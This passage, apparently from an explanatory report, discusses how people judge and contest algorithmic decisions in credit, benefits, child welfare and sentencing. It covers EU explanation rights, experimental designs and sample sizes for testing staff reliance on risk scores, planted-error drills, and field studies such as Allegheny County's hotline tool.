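The first version was the comparison group, so the experiment tested different explanations against one another rather than against a bare refusal.

The type of explanation significantly affected how well people judged the decisions, but according to the FCA, the effect depended on the type of error. The Australian finance industry body AFIA, in *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions*, reports that listing the data the algorithm used made wrong data harder to spot but helped people challenge flawed logic. Because this account is second-hand, the direction of these effects is less certain than the fact that they differed.

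A lender that knows its main problem is out-of-date credit records may therefore need to give a different explanation from one whose model ignores a relevant fact. The experiment also shows why people's confidence is a poor substitute for testing whether an explanation helps them. Lewis Silkin's *FCA publishes research note on role of AI in credit decisions* (2025), a law firm's summary, reports that consumers welcomed the extra information and felt more confident about disagreeing with the algorithm. However, the information did not help them with every kind of error.

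Real applicants might do better or worse than the participants, who judged profiles the researchers gave them. An applicant knows her own income and debts, which should help her find wrong data, but if she has just been refused, she may be more inclined to contest a sound decision.

### Legal rights to an explanation

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act each provide a right to an explanation.

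| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects | Decisions with such effects that a deployer bases on the output of most high-risk systems in Annex III, if the person considers that they harm her health, safety or fundamental rights |
| What the organisation must explain | The procedure and principles it actually used to process her data and reach the result | The system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision |
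| Who must explain | The organisation responsible for processing the data | The deployer |

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) set out what the GDPR requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22) in 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain data about her equal weight, and sent her a score showing very good credit standing. She could tell something was wrong because the score contradicted the refusal. A plausible low score would not have alerted her.

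The Court ruled that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and must show them which of their data the system used. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. For a credit profile, a national court could accept an explanation of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

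An explanation of that kind helps someone contest a decision only if they also know what data the firm holds. If a lender tells an applicant that she would have been approved with an income of £30,000, she can see the mistake if she earns £32,000, but at £28,000 she can't tell whether the threshold is reasonable. The Court noted that another part of Article 15 gives people access to their data so that they can check it.

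Making an explanation easy to read can conflict with making it possible to verify. An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the firm to disclose its formula, the values it had assigned to the customer, and comparable scores from the months before and after hers. The CJEU did not adopt this list as a minimum. If a firm argues that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

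The GDPR right does not cover every decision that an algorithm influences, but a company can't always avoid it by having a person sign the final decision. As Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains, the Court ruled in 2023 that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. Article 86 is broader in this respect because it also covers decisions that officials make with a high-risk system's help, but it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

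The starting date of Article 86 is open to argument. The 2024 text set 2 August 2026 for the Act's provisions on remedies, which include this article. But the article depends on the category of high-risk systems, and the obligations for those in Annex III have been postponed to 2 December 2027. Organisations would be prudent to prepare explanations now, but claimants should not count on enforcing the right before December 2027.

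### Why satisfaction is a poor measure

The CJEU treats an explanation as a means of contesting a decision. But the organisation that writes the explanation usually benefits when people accept the decision, because appeals take staff time and can lead to payments or bad publicity. In an invented example of how far these interests can diverge, a benefits office refuses 1,000 applications, 100 of them wrongly, and corrects every wrong refusal that someone contests.

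| | No explanation | Reassuring explanation | Explanation people can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals contested (of 100) | 30 | 15 | 60 |
| Sound refusals contested (of 900) | 90 | 45 | 90 |
| Total appeals | 120 | 60 | 150 |
| Wrong refusals that stand | 70 | 85 | 40 |

The reassuring explanation halves appeals and would probably do well in a satisfaction survey, but it leaves 15 more people without money they are entitled to. The explanation people can check doubles the number of errors the office corrects, but a manager with a target for reducing appeals would see it as a failure.

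An explanation may reassure people whatever it contains. Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, conclude from two experiments, one with 1,005 participants, that explanations of any form increased citizens' trust and trust-related behaviour. They suggest that people may respond to the government's effort to explain, regardless of what the explanation says. People may not need to read an explanation to be affected by it. *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency* reports that merely believing an explanation was available gave people an illusory sense of understanding, which could lead them to rely on the algorithm without good reason.

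An office can test whether an explanation helps claimants by showing it to people alongside past decisions known to be right or wrong, and recording which ones they would contest. It should also record their reasons, because a claimant who senses a mistake but can't identify it may still lose. In the FCA experiment, the lender told applicants that it would reconsider a decision only if they gave a valid reason.

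The readers should include people who claim benefits. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes research in which people who did not receive benefits overestimated how much recipients trusted AI in welfare decisions, even when rewarded for accuracy. A hypothetical right of appeal increased recipients' trust only slightly. The right could still be valuable to them, because people who distrust the system have more use for a way to get its mistakes corrected.

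## Choosing measures and testing them in the workplace

An office that wants its staff to catch more of a system's errors can choose from warnings, confidence scores, links to evidence, courses, practice and changes of procedure. Each of these has failed in at least one experiment. The office has a better chance of picking one that works if it first finds out what its own staff get wrong. It can do so in this order:

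1. Record how staff decide without the system.
2. Find the kinds of case in which the system fails.
3. Work out whether staff follow its advice too often, too rarely or in the wrong cases.
4. Choose a measure that addresses this fault.
5. Compare staff who have the measure with staff who don't.
6. Decide by a rule that managers wrote down before they saw the results.
7. Repeat the steps that matter after every update to the model.

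### Finding the fault

For the first two steps, the office needs closed cases with known right answers. It can't assume that every unappealed refusal was correct, because many claimants never contest a wrong decision. A safer method is to have two experienced officers review each case without seeing the system's output. Staff then decide the cases without the system's help, and the office runs the system on the same cases to see where staff and the system each make mistakes.

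In the third step, staff decide another set of cases with the advice, and the office looks at those in which their first answer differed from the advice. Suppose there are 100 such yes/no cases, and the system was right in 56 of the 70 ordinary ones but only six of the 30 that involved self-employed applicants. Staff would get the most right answers, 56 + 24 = 80, by following the system in the ordinary cases and overruling it in the other 30.

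If staff followed the system in 95 of the 100 cases, their main fault is over-reliance, and if they followed it in only 40, it is under-reliance. If they followed it in 70, they did so as often as they should, but if those 70 were spread evenly over both kinds of case, they would get only about 55 right. Their fault is then poor discrimination, like Anna's in the earlier example.

The office should also ask staff why they accepted the errors. Staff may have noticed some of the errors but lacked the time to check or the confidence to overrule the system. The office can test this by giving them similar cases with plenty of time and no record of who overruled the system. If they then catch errors that they miss in daily work, their working conditions are the problem.

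| Fault | Candidate measures | Sign that the measure has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Staff follow the system too often | Warnings about known failures; an answer before the advice; more time for checks | They reject more right advice but catch few extra errors |
| Staff follow it too rarely | Their own accuracy next to the system's on the same cases; the reason for its known errors | They accept more wrong advice too |
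| Staff follow it in the wrong cases | Warnings beside the cases concerned; corrected confidence scores; links to evidence; practice on errors | They accept more, or less, of both right and wrong advice |
| Staff doubt the right cases but can't solve them | A specialist; more information about the case | They reject more wrong advice but give as many wrong final answers |
| Staff see errors but don't overrule them | More time; simpler override forms; different targets | Their private opinions still differ from their recorded decisions |

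### Designing the comparison

Suppose the office finds that staff follow the system in the wrong cases, and wants to show them each applicant's income over the past 12 months. It randomly chooses half the staff to see this information with the advice. The other half, the untreated group, see the advice as before. If the office hasn't yet introduced the system, it also needs a group that works without any advice. Li and Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, recommend this kind of comparison in medicine, between the existing diagnostic pathway and the same pathway with AI, including the decisions that follow.

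Staff in the two groups may talk to each other. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) found in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* that staff at a child-protection hotline discussed puzzling scores across the room, even though the procedure assigns each report to one call screener and one supervisor. If one officer learns something useful from a new display, she may pass it on to a colleague in the untreated group, and the measure will then seem less effective than it is. Assigning whole teams instead of individuals reduces this problem, but the test then needs more people because members of a team tend to behave alike.

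Everyone in both groups should answer before seeing the advice, so that the office can tell whether the advice changed their minds. Answering first can change behaviour, but it affects both groups, so the comparison remains fair. If staff normally see the advice at once, the office should check the result later under normal conditions.

The test also needs planted errors, which are cases the office includes because the advice is wrong. The best source is the system's own past mistakes, since staff may find invented ones easier to spot. If the cases are closed, a wrong answer during the test harms nobody. The office then calculates separately how often each group accepted right advice and how often it accepted wrong advice.

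### How many people the test needs

Suppose staff accept 40% of the system's wrong advice, and the office wants to be able to detect a fall to 30%. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there and a 20% risk of missing one that is (80% power). These two choices give the figures 1.96 and 0.84 in the usual formula for the number of decisions in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.40 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.70] ÷ (0.40 − 0.30)² ≈ 353.

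The formula assumes that the 353 decisions about wrong advice are independent. But a trusting officer is likely to accept several errors and a sceptical one to reject several, so ten decisions by one person provide less information than ten decisions by ten people. If the correlation between one person's decisions is 0.1, the office has to multiply 353 by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9. It therefore needs about 671 decisions per group, or 68 people who each judge ten pieces of wrong advice.

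Without planted errors, each person would have to work through 100 cases to meet ten errors from a system that is 90% accurate. If the office plants ten errors among 30 correct recommendations, each person needs only 40 cases. Planting more errors per person reduces the number of people needed by less than one might expect. The test still needs 52 people per group with 20 errors each, and 44 with 40 errors each.

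Detecting small effects requires many people. To show a fall from 40% to 35%, the office would need about 279 people per group. With only 20 per group, it could reliably detect only a drop to about 22% or lower, a larger drop than most measures in this field have achieved. A small office can run the test jointly with others that use the same system. It can also have each person work both with and without the measure, in random order, though this doesn't suit training, because people who are trained first can't unlearn the lesson for the second half.

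### Deciding by a rule set beforehand

After a test, managers can nearly always find some figure that improved, such as speed or satisfaction, so they should agree in advance which result would justify the measure. They should base that criterion on the system's real error rate. In the test above, a quarter of the advice was wrong, so catching more errors raises accuracy more than it would in daily work, where errors are rarer.

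Suppose that in daily work, ten of every 100 recommendations are wrong. A measure that cuts the share of wrong recommendations staff accept from 40% to 30% prevents one mistake per 100 cases. But if the share of right recommendations they accept also falls by 1.1 percentage points, they make about one new mistake, which cancels the gain. If accepting a wrong recommendation does five times as much harm as rejecting a right one, acceptance of right recommendations can fall by about 5.6 points before the measure does more harm than good.

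If staff accept about 90% of correct recommendations, a test with 68 people per group, each seeing 30 correct recommendations, can measure a change in that rate only to within about 3.6 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to be useful if the harms differ by a factor of five, but not if they are equal. The office should check this before the test starts, when it can still add people or correct recommendations.

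The rule should also set the maximum acceptable extra time per case and specify what happens if the result is unclear. If the result is unclear and the measure takes staff time every day, the sensible default is to leave it out until there is better evidence.

### Drills in daily work

A test shows how people behave for a few hours or weeks. To learn whether they stay alert, an office can run ongoing drills, in which software occasionally replaces the system's output with a wrong one and records whether the officer accepts it. Airport security uses similar software to insert images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags.

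Misleading staff about real people can do serious harm. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied wrong risk scores that reached child-protection staff by accident, and note that a randomised field trial of this would not be ethically feasible. An office can avoid the danger by adding copies of closed cases to the normal queue, so that no claimant is waiting for the result. If staff would recognise old cases, the software can alter the output in a live one, but it must then block the officer's decision, reveal the change as soon as she responds, show her the real output and prompt her to decide again. The office must also keep altered outputs out of the claimant's file and the data used to retrain the model. In emergencies, where even a short delay can hurt someone, offices should run these tests in a simulator.

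Frequent planted errors change the behaviour the test is supposed to measure. In the earlier example about effort, a check was worth 36 seconds of an officer's time when 10% of the advice was wrong. When 25% is wrong, as in the test above, the same check is worth 90 seconds, so she has good reason to make checks that she would skip on a normal day. The test will make staff look more careful than they usually are. Staff may also start to dismiss any odd output as a drill, including correct advice about an unusual applicant.

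Drills can be much rarer than errors in a test because they continue for months. If an officer handles 60 cases a day and one in 200 is a drill, she meets about six a month, which adds only half a percentage point to the share of wrong advice. Fifty officers would handle about 300 drills a month, enough to estimate how often they accept wrong advice to within about seven points. The office should tell staff that drills take place, without saying when, and shouldn't use the results to rank individuals, because an officer who fears a bad score can protect herself by rejecting everything that looks strange.

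### What staff know that the system doesn't

*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare (2023)* points out that most studies of people working with AI are isolated trials in laboratories or on crowdsourcing platforms. These leave out the time limits, scarce resources and organisational pressures that shape decisions at work. De-Arteaga's team studied the accidental errors in a real workplace, the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where Kawakami and colleagues later interviewed staff.

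Since August 2016, the hotline's staff have used a tool that gives each report of possible abuse or neglect a risk score from 1 to 20. They decide whether to send an investigator. In the first version, cases with a high risk of a child's removal from home carried a "mandatory" label, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to leave them uninvestigated. A technical fault then fed wrong data into the model, making some scores too high or too low.

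Staff investigated 66% of all the cases with the mandatory label and 57% of those that carried it by mistake. The difference between correctly and mistakenly labeled cases is somewhat larger than nine points, because the 66% includes the mistakes. Staff did better when the displayed score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score, compared with about 30% of the others. After a visit, investigators opened a case for more than half of these underscored families and for 15% of the others, so the staff's doubts were often justified and didn't merely match the score the model should have calculated.

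De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could still hear the call and look up the original records, and that they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Participants in most laboratory experiments have neither advantage. New staff may also lack experience of making the decisions without the tool. Four of the nine call screeners Kawakami and colleagues interviewed had never done the job without it.

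The interviews show how staff used their extra knowledge. They discounted a high score when the father whose record had raised it was in jail and had no contact with the child. They also recognised when parents in custody disputes kept reporting each other, which raised the score without any new danger. According to GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a summary by the researchers, staff decisions also reduced racial disparities in the tool's recommendations.

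Staff learned most of this on their own. They had received only brief instruction in how to run the tool and read the score, and the county told them little about the model so that they couldn't manipulate its inputs. They guessed scores in advance as a game, or ran the tool with and without a family member to see what changed. Their guesses were often good, but they thought that including more people in a report raised the score, when extra children lowered it.

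Structured practice might teach such skills faster. In *Training Towards Critical Use*, a randomised online experiment by Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2023), novices practised screening reports with AI advice and came to disagree with the AI in patterns similar to those of experienced workers. This is promising, but it doesn't show that the novices' decisions were better, since experienced workers make mistakes too.

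The paper also raises a problem for the whole procedure, because the tool predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home within two years, while staff must decide whether the child needs a visit now. A worker can have a good reason to reject an accurate prediction, so an evaluator who counts every disagreement as an error will train staff to ignore their own useful judgement. When there is no clear right answer, an office can record why staff overrode the tool and measure what happens to people afterwards.

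### Pressure to agree

Some hotline staff followed the score against their own judgement. They knew that an analytics team discussed the number of overrides at monthly meetings, and one supervisor said that "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Staff also had to write an explanation each time they overrode a mandatory label. The designers intended this to prompt reflection, but staff found it tedious and pointless. Acceptance rates at the hotline therefore partly reflect pressure and paperwork, which a course on automation bias would not change.

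Defaults can add to this pressure. The county's human services department explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) that the software preselects an investigation for one group of high-risk reports and no investigation for one group of low-risk reports. Supervisors regularly change these selections.

### Two newer studies with different results

In Douglas County, Colorado, staff screened reports in teams and looked at a similar risk score only after making a first assessment. All had taken three hours of training on the tool. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of the teams' discussions of 207 reports, some of which came with a score. They found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision.

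Teams welcomed scores that matched their own judgment and ignored those in the middle of the scale. When a score contradicted their judgment, they usually explained it away, for instance by saying that it gave too much weight to a family's history. That criticism was sometimes fair, since the model left out the current report, but they never questioned the scores they agreed with, which had the same weakness. Some staff also admitted that they hadn't read the training materials. The office had used two of the recommended measures, training staff and having them decide before seeing the score, but the scores hardly affected their decisions.

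Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together*, report a much better result from a randomised trial with 4,681 cases in another child-protection agency. Teams could consult a risk score along with their usual information for randomly selected families, and did so in at least 73% of decisions. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams had access to the score than among those whose teams did not, while the overall rate of investigations stayed the same.

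Teams with the score made better choices about which reports to investigate, especially among the complicated ones, but they did not investigate more of the high-scoring children. An evaluator who measured only agreement with the score would therefore have judged the tool useless. The teams' notes suggest that the score saved them the work of piecing together a family's history and let them concentrate on what had changed.

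The 21% estimate is probably imprecise, because the benefit came from preventing the most serious harm, in the worst 1% of outcomes, which would be only about 47 cases in a trial of this size. The same pool of workers handled both groups, so what they learned from the tool may have improved their decisions without it and made the measured effect smaller. We can't conclude from the contrast with Douglas County that looking at the score earlier made the difference, because the agencies, tools and measured outcomes all differed.

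### Judges with other goals

In the early 2000s, Virginia's courts introduced risk scores for people convicted of nonviolent felonies, to help judges keep low-risk offenders out of jail and prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared defendants just on either side of the cutoff for recommending an alternative to jail. Those who narrowly qualified were six percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. So judges responded to the scores, but they gave an alternative sentence to fewer than half of the people for whom the tool recommended one.

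Overall, the scores did not reduce imprisonment, and the researchers found no reliable evidence that they reduced reoffending. Judges also seemed to use them less over time. One reason was that judges were lenient with young defendants. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gave them high scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for a milder sentence. These judges relied too little on good advice if the only aim was to predict reoffending, but they were also applying a principle that the score left out.

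Training judges to follow the scores would have widened the gap in imprisonment between young and older defendants. In simulations of full compliance, the gap grew by 15 percentage points, compared with four points in practice. In the version published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac conclude that strict adherence would have reduced imprisonment but led to longer sentences for young people. Lawmakers have to decide whether that trade-off is acceptable, and it can't be settled by measuring how much judges rely on the scores.

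Judges also told the researchers that they face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for jailing someone who would not have reoffended. A benefits officer may face similar incentives if her managers investigate every wrong payment but no wrong refusals. The office should look for such incentives in the third step, before it concludes that its staff don't understand the system.

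### After a model update

In 2018, the Allegheny model's developers added the type of allegation to its data, at staff's request, and removed public welfare records. Years later, staff were still correcting for faults that the model no longer had. One call screener told the researchers that allegations had no effect on the score, then saw it rise after new ones were entered. A supervisor still thought that receiving public assistance helped raise scores.

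After each update, an office can run the new version on the closed cases from the first step and compare the errors one by one, instead of repeating the whole procedure. If the old and new versions are each wrong in 20 of 200 cases, their accuracy is the same, but 12 of the new version's errors may be in cases that the old version got right. The office then has to replace outdated warnings and practice cases, and check whether confidence scores still match accuracy.

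If a changed model makes the same kinds of error as before, a month of drills can show whether staff still catch them. If the kinds of error are new, or staff accept more wrong advice in the drills than before, the office needs a new comparison. Some suppliers change their models without notice, so an office should ask for notice in the contract and also run a fixed set of cases every week to detect changes.

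Changes in the organisation can make old results just as unreliable. After the Douglas County recordings, the developers updated the tool, the teams began meeting online, and the agency began investigating a smaller share of reports. Eiermann and colleagues warn that their findings may no longer hold under these conditions.
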